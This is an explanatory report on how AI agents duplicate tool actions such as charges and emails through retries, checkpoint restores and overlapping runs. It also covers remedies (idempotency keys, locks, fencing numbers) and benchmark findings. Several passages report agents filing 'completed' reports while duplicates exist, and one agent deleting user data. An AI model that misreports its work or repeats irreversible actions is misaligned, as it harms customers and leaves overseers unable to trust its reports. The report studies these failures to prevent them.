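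A messaging system that guarantees at-least-once delivery will send a message again if it isn't sure the first copy arrived. HTTP, the web's request protocol, limits this kind of repetition. In a message to the HTTP working group, Jeffries restates the rule that a proxy, which relays requests between client and service, must not automatically retry a request that isn't idempotent. But *Retrying HTTP Requests*, an older IETF draft by Nottingham, reported that some clients and proxies did retry requests automatically, inconsistently and arguably against the spirit of the standard. The draft also warned that newer ways of opening a connection quickly made it possible for a request to arrive twice.

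Li concludes that only a key sent with the original request can prevent the duplicate, so better reasoning in the model doesn't help. The agent or its harness has to attach the key before anything has gone wrong.

### Retries that the model never sees

The harness, or a library it uses, may also repeat a request without telling the model. LangChain documents an optional component that retries failed tool calls. By default, it makes up to three attempts and covers every tool. The model receives an error message only if the last attempt fails.

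Suppose the payment company makes the charge on every attempt, but the first two confirmations get lost. When the third arrives, the customer has paid $120 and the model receives a single success message. Even a model that always checks after a timeout wouldn't check here, because it received no timeout error. If the third confirmation also gets lost, the model receives an error and a read-back would show three charges, but the agent would then have to refund two of them.

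Retries can multiply when they happen at several layers. The tianpan.co blog post *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (2026) describes agents in which the network client, the agent framework and the software that schedules the steps all retry independently, and the model may then call the tool again. If three nested layers each make three attempts and no confirmation ever arrives, the service receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one charge. In the post's own example, one call results in four charges.

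There seems to be no good count of how often this happens in deployed systems. In *At-least-once tool calls*, a post on the forum of the agent framework CrewAI, a developer reports real duplicates from retried calls but gives no figures. At least one supplier, Composio, has changed its software. According to its *Tool Execution Retries*, its libraries for connecting agents to outside services no longer automatically repeat non-idempotent writes after timeouts, rate limits or server errors. The change came with version 0.16.0 for Python and 0.14.0 for TypeScript, so an agent built on an older version may still repeat these writes.

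When silent retries are turned off, the model must decide whether to repeat a failed call without knowing whether the first attempt took effect. Composio's command-line program can help by labeling a failed tool call "safe" to repeat or "check-first", which means the tool may have run before the request failed (Composio release notes, 2026). The model still doesn't know whether the tool ran, but the "check-first" label stops it from treating the error as proof that the tool didn't run.

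### Code that fails at its third call

Duplicates can also arise when the network works. Many agents write a short program that makes several tool calls, which the harness then runs, instead of calling tools one at a time. Suppose the billing agent writes code to charge the three customers in turn, and a mistyped field name makes the third call fail after the first two charges have gone through. The agent reads the error, corrects the field name, and runs the whole program again. The first two customers pay $80 each and the third pays $40.

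In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) looked for this pattern in 13,988 recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing Python code. They found 1,897 code blocks that failed after at least one write call. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and repeated the earlier writes.

Many such repeats do no damage, so the researchers replayed a sample of 200 failures and compared the databases before the failed block, after it, and at the end of the run. They confirmed that 145 blocks had taken partial effect. Of the 143 whose outcome was clear, 30 led to a harmful action that was still uncorrected at the end of the run. After weighting for how the researchers drew the sample, the share was about a quarter. Twenty of the 30 harmful actions were duplicates. In the other ten cases, the agent deleted data it should have left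 alone or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one shopping app, and only nine of the 200 sampled failures involved models from 2026, so the share may be quite different for current agents doing other work.

An agent can avoid this kind of duplicate, unlike one caused by a late commit, by checking the list of charges before it reruns the code. The failure shows up at once, and the two finished charges are already in the list.

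A limit on total writes may make matters worse. If the harness allows three charges, the failed block has already used two. The corrected block charges the first customer again, reaches the limit, and never gets to the third customer, the only one who still owes money. A limit of one charge per customer prevents the duplicates, but the program may stop at the first refused charge, before reaching the third customer, unless the code carries on after a refusal.

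A repeat can also be hard to detect if the agent rewrites the call. In one AppWorld task, the open model gpt-oss-20b kept creating the same address under new names, so a detector that compares fingerprints of calls would have missed the repeats.

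## How do separate runs come to do the same work twice?

When a duplicate run charges a customer again, neither run's history shows an error. The cause is how the second run started and what information it could get about the first.

### Runs that overlap

In the simplest case, a scheduled run starts before the previous one has finished. Suppose a firm starts its billing agent every hour to charge any customer with a payment due. One morning the payment company is slow, and the 9:00 run is still working when the 10:00 run starts. The 10:00 run lists the charges, finds that the third customer hasn't paid, and charges $40. The 9:00 run still has that customer on the list it made an hour earlier, and charges another $40 at 10:02.

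Both runs checked before they wrote, but the 9:00 run's check was out of date by the time it acted. Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which run acts first. Checking again just before each charge shortens the gap between checking and charging, but two runs that check within the same second can still both find no earlier charge and both charge.

Queues, which are lists of jobs for worker programs to take, can also cause duplicate runs. A queue can't distinguish a crashed worker from a slow one, so many queues hide a job for a fixed period after handing it out, then offer it again if no worker has reported it finished. If the period is 15 minutes and the agent needs 20, a second agent starts the job while the first is still working on it. An agent's running time depends on how many turns the model takes, so a period that suits most runs will be too short for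 some.

People can also give two agents the same task, for example when a manager and a bookkeeper each ask for the month's billing. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects problems that users reported in 12 agent frameworks. They include a team of CrewAI agents that ran twice and resent emails, and parallel agents in the coding tool OpenHands that repeated each other's changes. These reports show that duplicates happen, but not how often.

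### What runs again after a pause or a crash

Many frameworks save a run's state in a checkpoint so that the run can continue after a crash or a wait for human approval. A checkpoint restores only the run's own state. If it was saved before the run charged a customer, the restored run continues as if the charge had never happened.

In LangGraph, developers build an agent from nodes, pieces of code that each carry out a step. A node can call an "interrupt" to wait for a person. When the person responds, the whole node restarts from its beginning rather than from the line where it stopped, according to LangChain's current documentation. A node that charges a customer and then asks the bookkeeper to approve the receipt therefore charges the customer again after the approval. If it asks for three approvals in turn, it charges the customer four times, once at the start and once after each approval.

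The documentation advises developers to put writes after the interrupt or in a separate node. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Setu complains that splitting nodes feels needlessly elaborate and asks whether a node can detect that it is resuming. Setu had found an internal marker for this, but it also switches on during ordinary retries. The manual for CloudWeGo's *Eino*, another framework, describes a similar restart, but there the node's original input is lost unless the developer saved it.

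A crash can cause finished nodes to run again, not only the interrupted one. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks using simple programs in place of a language model, so the results don't depend on a model's choices. In LangGraph 1.2.9, nodes that had finished before an approval pause did not run again. After a crash, however, a finished step ran again even though LangGraph had saved its result. Khan killed the test program after each of its five saves in turn. Finished work ran again after the first four saves, and after the fifth the run was already complete. Khan quotes LangGraph's documentation as saying that successful nodes do not run again.

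The other frameworks behaved differently:

- CrewAI repeated a finished step when it restored a checkpoint, contrary to its documentation. Its internal counter still showed the correct total because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from the beginning. Only a separate record of outside effects revealed the duplicate.
- LlamaIndex Workflows also repeated earlier work with one method of waiting for a person, but its documentation warns developers about this.
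- pydantic-graph repeated nothing after a crash in the middle of a step, because it could not resume at all.

A firm that checks only the agent's saved state could therefore conclude that a customer who paid twice had paid once. Khan works alone and has not yet released the test code. Newer versions of LangGraph have come out since these tests and may behave differently.

One approval can also start the same work several times, for instance if a bookkeeper double-clicks "approve" and two processes handle the clicks. Khan had between two and 16 processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at almost the same moment. Across 400 trials, the approved write took effect 2,628 times instead of 400, close to the maximum of 2,640. LangGraph doesn't firmly record the approval as used until the approved step has finished. If that step is a payment that takes two seconds, clicking again during that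 time can start another payment.

### Requests that change after a restart

An idempotency key can prevent a repeated charge only if the restarted run sends the same key as the first. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that transfers $500 to Bob under a random reference number. The agent then crashes, and its harness restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the second request as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000.

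In the paper's experiment, the transfer went through twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The experiment used the coding agent Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank, with the checkpoint placed just before the transfer. The result shows what a badly placed checkpoint can do but doesn't measure how often agents restore one. The paper presents this as an attack in which Bob causes the crash, but an accidental crash would have the same effect. If the harness created the reference number and saved it in the checkpoint, and the agent sent that number again, the bank could recognise the repeat.

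Trofimov and Novikov describe similar results from *When to Cross the Rubicon*, a 2026 preprint by Mohammadi and colleagues on duplicate effects after crashes. By their account, agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries (44%). The preprint found in 30 live runs that an agent's report of completion could hide duplicated effects. The scoring program of τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, also accepted a duplicated refund.

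The preprint treats this as an output-commit problem, an old difficulty in crash recovery. A system that returns to an earlier internal state can't take back what it has already sent to the outside world. The preprint proposes that the software running the agent control the identity of each operation, so that the model no longer has to invent a key.

*ACRFence* proposes a different remedy, in which a program between the agent and its tools records every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the record. If only the reference number has changed, the program returns the earlier answer without sending the request. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested this, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes. If it mistook a new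 $40 charge for a repeat, the firm would lose the $40.

A record of calls is also incomplete if the agent crashes after the service makes the charge but before the agent saves the result. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) addresses this by recording each attempt before sending it. If the run restarts and finds an attempt with no result, it stops. Someone can then either supply the result, so that the write does not run again, or declare the attempt abandoned, so that it runs once more. Declaring it abandoned still causes a duplicate charge if the service had already made the first one.

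### Runs that have lost their record

A new run may have no record of earlier work. In LangGraph, a label called a thread ID determines which saved state to load, and LangChain warns that a new ID starts with an empty state. If an employee restarts a stuck billing run under a new ID, the agent starts with no record of earlier charges. Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks, can build a second copy of everything if the state file listing the first is missing.

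The restarted agent can still list the charges, but a charge that commits late may be missing. For jobs that wait on approval in another system, LangChain recommends saving the job's identifier before pausing. The resumed run can then look up that job instead of submitting another. If the agent crashes after submitting the job but before saving the identifier to the checkpoint, it has to search for the job by other means.

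### Run identifiers and locks

A run identifier helps prevent duplicates if it names the work, for example "billing-2026-10". Before doing the work, each run enters this name in a shared database that rejects a second entry with the same name. A random identifier for each run would not catch duplicates, because no two would match.

The database must check for the name and add it in a single step. Otherwise two runs can both find the name missing and both add it. Khan traced LangGraph's repeated approvals to a similar gap between the check and the write. Letting only one process claim an approval in the shared database stopped the duplicates in all ten trials on each of two database systems.

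A run identifier can also block necessary work. If the first run crashes after charging two of three customers, its recorded identifier blocks the restart that should charge the third. Recording "started" and "finished" separately helps, but someone still has to decide when to treat an unfinished run as crashed.

A lock lets only one run do the work at a time. The 9:00 billing run would still hold the lock at 10:00, so the 10:00 run would wait or skip its turn. If it waits, it must list the charges again after getting the lock, because any earlier list may be out of date.

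Locks can fail in three ways. A lock doesn't stop anyone who doesn't check it, such as an employee who charges a customer by hand. It also fails if it doesn't cover every machine that might do the work. The default version of Khan's repair worked only within each process, and two processes still duplicated the write in all ten trials. A run that crashes while holding a lock may never release it, and then no run can finish the billing.

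### Leases and fencing numbers

A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it, so a crashed run can't block the work forever. But a run that stops renewing its lease may only have paused, for example because its computer froze. It can later resume where it stopped and may not detect that its lease has expired.

A fencing number, which increases each time a new run takes the lease, deals with this. Suppose only the third customer is left to charge. Run A gets a 60-second lease with number 33 and pauses for 75 seconds, so run B takes over with number 34:

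| Time | What happens | If the service checks numbers | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A gets the lease with number 33 and finds no charge | Customer has paid $0 | Customer has paid $0 |
| 3 s | A pauses | $0 | $0 |
| 60 s | A's lease expires | $0 | $0 |
| 61 s | B gets the lease with number 34 and finds no charge | $0 | $0 |
| 65 s | B charges $40 with number 34 | $40 | $40 |
| 78 s | A wakes and requests $40 with number 33 | Service refuses, still $40 | $80 |

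The service has recorded number 34 and rejects anything lower. A could check its own lease before charging, but it might pause again between that check and the charge. Jarmak makes the same point about a worker that is never notified that it has lost its authority. The worker behaves correctly given the information it has, and only a check at the system it is trying to change can stop it.

The order of events still matters. Suppose B finds no charge at 61 seconds but doesn't send its own until 80. A's request, numbered 33, arrives at 78, before the service has received any higher number. The service accepts it, then accepts B's charge as well. To prevent this, B should register number 34 with the service before listing the charges. Once 34 is registered, no request numbered 33 can take effect, so if an up-to-date list shows no charge, A hasn't charged the customer and won't do so later.

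This would also remove the doubt caused by late commits, provided the service compares the numbers when the charge takes effect. If it compares them only when the request arrives, it could accept a charge that then waits in a queue while B takes over. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) likewise concludes that the service has to check permissions at the moment of the write, because someone may withdraw a permission after the agent last checked.

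A fencing number doesn't prevent the current holder from repeating finished work. If A had charged the first two customers before it paused, B could charge them again with number 34, and the service would accept both charges. B still has to check what A did. An ordinary email service has no field for a fencing number. A firm can put its own gateway in front of the service to check the numbers, but the gateway can't take back a request it has already forwarded.

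### An outdated check at AWS

An Amazon outage in October 2025 shows how two copies of the same program can interfere with each other, even in automation without AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that maintained DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of network addresses. One program planned which addresses to list, and three copies of another, the DNS Enactor, independently applied those plans.

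Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place. While one Enactor was held up by unusually long delays, a second applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up to delete old ones. Because its check was out of date, the first Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main regional entry. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so staff had to intervene. Customers had trouble reaching DynamoDB in that region for almost three hours.

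AWS already made each update in a transaction, which kept the update internally consistent but did not stop an old plan from replacing a new one. A fencing check, which compares plan numbers at the moment of each update, would have rejected the old plan. Making every write idempotent, or safe to repeat, would not have prevented the outage, because both harmful writes already were.

The same outage also disrupted leases in EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual computers. EC2 uses leases to keep track of its physical servers, and many expired while DynamoDB was unavailable. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines that managed the leases. Every server had a lease again about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

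## How often do current agents duplicate their actions?

Nobody seems to have published a count of duplicated charges or emails from agents in ordinary use. Most of the available figures come from experiments in which researchers cause a failure on purpose and record what the agent does next. The largest of these dates from September and uses LIMBO, the set of simulated services that Li built for *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*

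### How LIMBO tests an agent

The six services handle social media posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. An agent gets one of twelve kinds of task, such as charging two or three customers and then emailing the finance team. The simulator attaches a fault to one particular write, for example the second charge, and every model faces the same task with the same fault. There are twelve faults:

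- Four are timeouts. The write never takes effect, has already taken effect, takes effect 90 seconds after the request, or takes effect at some point between 40 seconds and two hours after it.
- Two are general server errors, one after the write took effect and one where it never does.
- One is a timeout halfway through a batch.
- One is redelivery of a single request.
- Four are clear refusals: a temporary interruption, a rate limit, a lasting outage and a renamed field. In all four, nothing took effect.

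The agent can look up most of its writes, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated human operator, who checks what happened and answers 15 simulated minutes later. Finally, the agent files a report with a status and a list of any operations it is unsure about. A program then scores the run from its ledger of effects, without a language model as judge.

Li ran 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at one task, with nine models from five companies. The main duplicate rates come from 7,484 of these, in which the agents worked in a simple harness with no added safeguards.

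### Duplicate rates by fault

Li classes six of the nine models as frontier models. These six duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes after a lost acknowledgement and in 8% after a server error that hid a successful write. The rate was 56% under late commits and 74% under redelivery.

| Model | Lost acknowledgement, misleading server error or partial batch | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
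| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The first column covers faults that an agent can resolve by checking immediately. Four of the frontier models almost never duplicated a write on these faults, so nearly all of the 8% duplication rate after misleading server errors must come from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, together duplicated 18% of writes after a lost acknowledgement and 47% after a misleading server error. GPT-4.1 did worst, but it completed only 87% of its planned episodes, and Li leaves it out of the combined figures.

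This kind of checking fails when writes commit late. Of 297 episodes in which the agent repeated the write within a minute of the timeout, 69% ended with a duplicate. In another 123, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating it, and all of them ended with a duplicate. Waiting may not have caused the higher rate, since nearly all of those 123 involved services whose lists update late. Of the 84 episodes in which the agent never repeated the write, about 83 ended with neither a duplicate nor a missing write.

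GPT-6 Astra's 25% rate under late commits looks like a real advantage over Claude Opus 5.5, since their 95% intervals (13 to 42% for Astra, 51 to 82% for Opus) do not overlap. Many of the smaller differences in the late-commit column could be due to chance, because the episodes come from only twelve kinds of task.

The 74% in the redelivery column almost entirely reflects the mix of services in the simulation rather than the models' behavior. In the tasks Li lists, roughly a quarter of the writes that can receive a fault are idempotent or accept an idempotency key. When a write accepted a key, frontier models attached one 98% of the time without instructions. Redelivery duplicated nearly all the other writes. A firm whose tools mostly accept keys would have a much lower rate. The same mix limits how many duplicates late commits can cause. If only about 74% of the writes are vulnerable, a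 late-commit duplicate rate of 56% of all writes means that about three quarters of the vulnerable ones were duplicated.

Li's statistical breakdown supports this. Where an immediate check resolves the fault, the choice of model accounts for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. Under late commits and redelivery, the choice of model accounts for only 8%, while the tool contract (what a tool guarantees about its writes) accounts for 81%. The harness made little difference: three command-line harnesses that developers use (Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) had overall duplicate rates of 27 to 30%, compared with 26% for the simple harness.

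### When agents ask for help

Frontier agents duplicated writes less often when the service gave them no way to check whether a write had succeeded. When a non-idempotent write took effect despite an error, they duplicated it 28% of the time if the service's list updated immediately, 31% if it updated late, and 13% if there was no list. They turned to the human operator in 87% of episodes without a list, but when there was one they usually relied on it, even if it could not yet show the write.

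The 13% depends on Li's simulated operator being able to see whether each write took effect. A real bookkeeper may see the same empty list of charges as the agent. The duplicate rate hardly changed when the operator never answered (26%, against 28% when the operator answered), but that comparison covers all kinds of service, and agents asked for help in only a minority of cases.

Li found no sign that agents take more care with irreversible writes, such as emails, than with reversible ones, such as charges that can be refunded. After an ambiguous error, agents repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference may be due to chance, but the test could not establish that the two rates are equal.

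### The effect of the words "exactly once"

Every LIMBO task ends with a sentence asking the agent to make each action happen exactly once. A manager who asks an agent to do the month's billing would probably not add this. Li removed the sentence for six models and compared the same episodes with and without it:

| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate check resolves it | 12% | 22% |
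| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

For faults that a check resolves, most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The very low rates for frontier models therefore partly reflect careful instructions, and weaker models need those instructions much more.

Tool descriptions also affect how often agents duplicate actions. When Li removed the descriptions' statements about how quickly each service's lists update, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a matched set of episodes. Rewording the general instructions to the agent and explicitly warning that a write was not idempotent each had almost no effect.

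### What agents report afterwards

The agent reported the task as completed in 90% (interval 78 to 96%) of the 1,279 LIMBO episodes with at least one duplicate. In 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. A bookkeeper relying on these reports would have had no reason to check the charges.

An agent can file such a report without being careless. Under redelivery, the agent received only a confirmation, so it had no reason to suspect a second copy. Under a late commit, the first request may take effect after the agent files its report, in which case the report may have been true when filed. Other cases are harder to excuse. In one run that Li prints, GPT-5.4 mini received a server error after sending an email, immediately sent the email again, and reported completion. The 90% figure shows that an agent's report is poor evidence that no duplicate exists. Because it combines all these cases,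 it does not measure how often agents conceal duplicates they have reason to suspect.

### From a percentage to duplicates per day

These rates apply only after a fault has occurred. In episodes without a fault, agents duplicated nothing. When the request had never taken effect, they duplicated a write in 0.6% of episodes and completed the task in 99%. To estimate duplicates in practice, a firm also needs to know how often each fault occurs among its own writes.

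Suppose a firm's agents make 1,000 writes a day and five of them commit late. At the frontier rate of 56%, the agents would create 5 × 0.56 = 2.8 duplicates a day, or about 20 a week. The five is an assumption, since LIMBO does not measure how often real services commit late. If late commits were a hundred times rarer, the firm would get one duplicate about every 36 days.

The choice of model matters much less here. With five late commits a day, GPT-6 Astra's rate gives 1.25 duplicates and Grok 4.7's gives 3.6, about three times as many. Lost acknowledgements would have to be very common to matter, since at a duplication rate of 0.5% it would take 560 of them a day to produce 2.8 duplicates.

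The 56% may not hold outside the simulation. Li modelled the services on documented conventions, but chose the 90-second delay and the mix of tools. Most tasks are fairly short, with about ten writes in the longest, so the results provide little evidence about loops or about work lost when a harness shortens the history. The study is a preprint by a single author, who plans to release the code and data on publication. Random variation is a smaller concern. Li ran 868 episodes a second time, and 96% of them gave the same result on whether there was a duplicate.

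### Unjustified retries that did no harm

An agent may repeat a charge without evidence that the first request failed. If that request did fail, LIMBO records no duplicate, but RetryBench, which Liu and colleagues released in October, still counts the retry as unsupported.

RetryBench gives a model one decision in one of four software tasks, such as publishing a release or posting a review comment. In each task, a call has timed out and a lookup shows nothing. The model can repeat the call with or without an idempotency key, wait, stop, or leave the matter unresolved. A program then replays that choice in each of the three situations that could explain the empty lookup. Repeating the call without valid protection produces a duplicate in two of them.

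In the first study, the prompt explained how keys work and supplied a valid key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used it correctly in all 40 decisions under every wording. GPT-5.6 Luna did too, until the researchers added a second, invalid key. When they labelled that key "Candidate recovery key", Luna made a protected retry in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the invalid key in 11 and left 19 unresolved. When they labelled it "Alternative key string", Luna made a protected retry in 39 of 40.

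Those 11 bad decisions show why the separate count is useful. Replaying each one in three situations gives 33 outcomes, of which 22 are duplicates and 11 are correct by luck. A test that included only the lucky situation would score all 11 decisions as successes. Counting only duplicates can also mislead. With a third label, "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", Luna caused no duplicates but completed the task safely in only 22 of 40 decisions. Counting duplicates alone would not distinguish this from the earlier result of 39 of 40.

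The second study offered no key and described the lookup only vaguely, so no retry was justified. Terra still repeated the call in 139 of 144 decisions when "retry" came later in the list of options, and in 38 of 48 when it came first. Liu and colleagues draw no conclusion about which order is better, but the difference suggests that a retry rate measured with a single prompt depends partly on that prompt's layout.

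An agent's behavior in a single decision may also be a poor guide to its behavior over a whole task. In one of the supporting tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions, but in LIMBO the same model duplicated 65% of writes under late commits. The tasks and settings differ, so this is not a direct comparison. One plausible reason for the gap is that a LIMBO agent can make up to 40 calls and still has a task to finish, so it has more chances to retry.

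### Why other experiments report higher rates

Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) introduced the method of comparing identical timeouts in which the call either had or had not succeeded. It covers 81 software engineering task templates and five models. According to Li's summary, the models blindly repeated the call about half the time unless they had a stable key or a way to query the call's status. LIMBO's figure after a lost acknowledgement was only 0.5%, but most LIMBO services let the agent look up what happened, and frontier agents usually did so. Sun's test also leaves out late-updating lists and half-finished writes.

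*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found duplicates in 512 of 960 trials (53%) with a lost acknowledgement. The trials used two small Llama models, and the harness automatically repeated any failed call up to three times, so the result does not show how often a model would repeat a call on its own. All 400 trials in the five workflows where the service had no protection against repeats produced a duplicate, so the 53% depends on how many of the chosen services could reject a repeat.

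*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* calls for similar caution. Its baseline agent has instructions to repeat a failed call without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so its duplicates are partly a result of the prompt. The experiment tests what a safer wrapper adds to one model on two tasks.

### Failures that nobody injected

The AppWorld failures that Trofimov and Novikov reported in November came from the agents' own code, not from an injected fault. Of the 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to uncorrected harm, and 20 of those 30 were duplicate actions.

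The plain share is 21%, but the researchers' estimate is 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6 to 34.4%. The difference comes from how they drew the sample. They had 1,403 candidate failures from models released before 2025 and 514 from later ones, and took 100 from each group. Each sampled failure from the older group therefore stands for about 14 failures, and each one from the newer group for about 5. Harm followed 18 of 61 confirmed failures in the older group and 12 of 82 in the newer, so the weighted share is

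(18 × 14.03 + 12 × 5.14) ÷ (61 × 14.03 + 82 × 5.14) ≈ 314 ÷ 1,277 ≈ 24.6%.

Of the 82 cases in the newer group, 77 came from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Only five came from other recent models, and one of those was harmful. Five cases are far too few to judge current frontier agents, so the newer group's lower rate does not show that agents have improved.

The failures here arose at their natural rate, so these figures also allow a rough estimate of how often harmful recoveries occur, which is not possible with LIMBO. The calculation's estimated 314 harmful recoveries were among candidates from about 14,000 runs, or roughly two per 100 runs. About two thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample were duplicates. The estimate leaves out harm after failures that could not be confirmed from the database snapshots. Applying it to a billing agent would also be risky, since nearly all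 the confirmed cases came from one shopping app.

Deciding whether a recovery was harmful also required judgement. Two language models independently labelled each recovery, and their labels matched in 169 of 200 cases. One of the researchers reviewed all the harmful cases and the resolved disagreements. In a separate check of 60 cases where the labels matched, the researcher chose the same label in 59.

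### Harm that a count of duplicates misses

Trofimov and Novikov also tested how much of the harm an automatic search for repeated calls would find. Their rule flags a recovery if the agent's next block of code calls a function that had already completed a write in the failed block. It excludes functions that are safe to repeat and does not compare the details of the calls.

This test used the wider sample, including failures without confirmed partial effects. The sample contained 51 harmful recoveries, and the agents left 49 of them unrepaired. The rule was right in 91% of the cases it flagged, and it found 21 of the 28 duplications (75%). But it found only 41% of all the harm, and 15% of the harm done by models from 2025 and 2026.

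In 23 of the 30 cases it missed, the agent deleted something it should have kept or made a wrong write for the first time, rather than repeating an earlier action. In three of its recoveries, gpt-oss-20b emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. It also saved an address with the text of a message in place of the street.

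## What makes a repeated action harmless?

A second request to charge $40 does no harm if the payment company recognises it as a retry of the first. An idempotency key, a unique label for each intended charge, makes this possible.

### How a key works

Suppose the harness labels the third customer's charge with the invoice number, "INV-1043". It saves this key and sends it with the request. The payment company then looks for the key in its records:

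- If the key is new, the company records it, makes the charge and saves the result under the key.
- If the key already has a result, the company makes no charge and returns the saved result.
- If a request with this key is still running, the company turns the new one away, and the agent can try again later.

*Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article by the payment company Stripe, describes how a server can make a repeated payment request harmless. If the first response gets lost, the server answers the repeat with the saved result, so the customer pays only once.

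Li's second proposition states when this is enough. It assumes that the service carries out each key at most once, returns the original outcome to any repeat, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. An agent that keeps resending with the same key until it gets a confirmation then achieves exactly-once, whatever happened to the first request:

| What happened to the first request | What the repeat does |
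|---|---|
| The service never carried it out | Makes the charge |
| It took effect, but the confirmation got lost | Returns the saved result |
| It is still waiting in a queue | Makes the charge, and the original does nothing when its turn comes |
| A batch stopped after two of three charges | Makes only the third charge |
| The network delivered it twice | No repeat is needed, because the second copy had no effect |

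Every copy of the request, including a delayed original, carries the same key, so at most one takes effect. Resending until a confirmation arrives ensures that at least one does, provided that a confirmation eventually comes. In a lasting outage, the agent has to give up without knowing the outcome, but anyone who later resends the request with the same key can find out safely.

### What the key depends on

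The idempotency key must be the same on every attempt, including the first. Li examined repeats after late commits in a version of LIMBO where every write that needed a key accepted one. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Of the 56 repeats whose first attempt had no key, 68% produced duplicates. In two more cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

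Stripe's software libraries can generate idempotency keys and retry requests automatically, according to its *Advanced error handling*. Each key covers only the library's retries of one call. If the model calls the tool again, the library would presumably generate a new key, and the customer could pay twice.

A retry must match the original request's details as well as its idempotency key. Stripe compares the two requests and returns an error if they differ, according to its current reference page, *Idempotent requests*. A retry that changes $40 to $45 therefore fails. The agent shouldn't respond by choosing a new key, because the $40 charge may already have gone through.

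The service also has to remember the key for long enough. In the first version of its API, Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and treats a key reused after its removal as a new request. A billing run that crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday with the same keys could therefore charge customers again. Adyen, another payment company, keeps keys for at least seven days but doesn't check them across its regional services. After a gap of several days, the agent should check the list of charges before sending any more. The list is also more reliable by then, because a request sent before the crash is unlikely to still be in a queue.

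### What happened when every write accepted a key

In LIMBO's standard tools, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key, and Li suspects that many real services offer fewer. To measure the effect of the missing keys, Li added support for them to all eleven, documented the new field in the tool descriptions and changed nothing else. Four models attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

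Li also tested a guard, a layer of fewer than 200 lines of code between the agent and its tools. It attaches keys where a tool accepts them and checks whether a write took effect before letting an identical one through. It blocks a repeat that it can't check, and it tells the model when an outcome is unknown. The duplicate rates were:

| Fault | Normal tools | Normal tools and guard | Keys on every write | Keys and guard |
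|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The guard alone fixes the faults that a check can resolve, but not the other two. Adding keys raised exactly-once success to 99%. In each of four harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated 35 to 37% of writes with the normal tools and none once every write accepted a key.

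### Conditional writes and status queries

Some services don't accept idempotency keys but can make a write conditional. For example, an agent can ask the service to charge invoice INV-1043 only if it is unpaid, and the service checks and charges in one step. The first request changes the invoice to "paid", so a repeat fails the condition.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) compared writes that require a particular state with unconditional writes. Xu fed recorded model responses through several versions of an agent's harness and dropped or delayed the service's replies. The versions without protection repeated all 16 additions to an alert list and all 17 ticket updates. They repeated none of the 17 changes that required a case to be in a particular state, because the service refused the second request each time.

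The agent can't tell from a refusal who changed the state. If the invoice is already paid, the agent's first request may have paid it, or the customer may have paid by bank transfer. A condition on a status can also become true again. For example, a delayed request to close a ticket only if it is open will still succeed if it arrives after a colleague has reopened the ticket. Checking a version number that rises with every change prevents this, because the number never returns to an earlier value.

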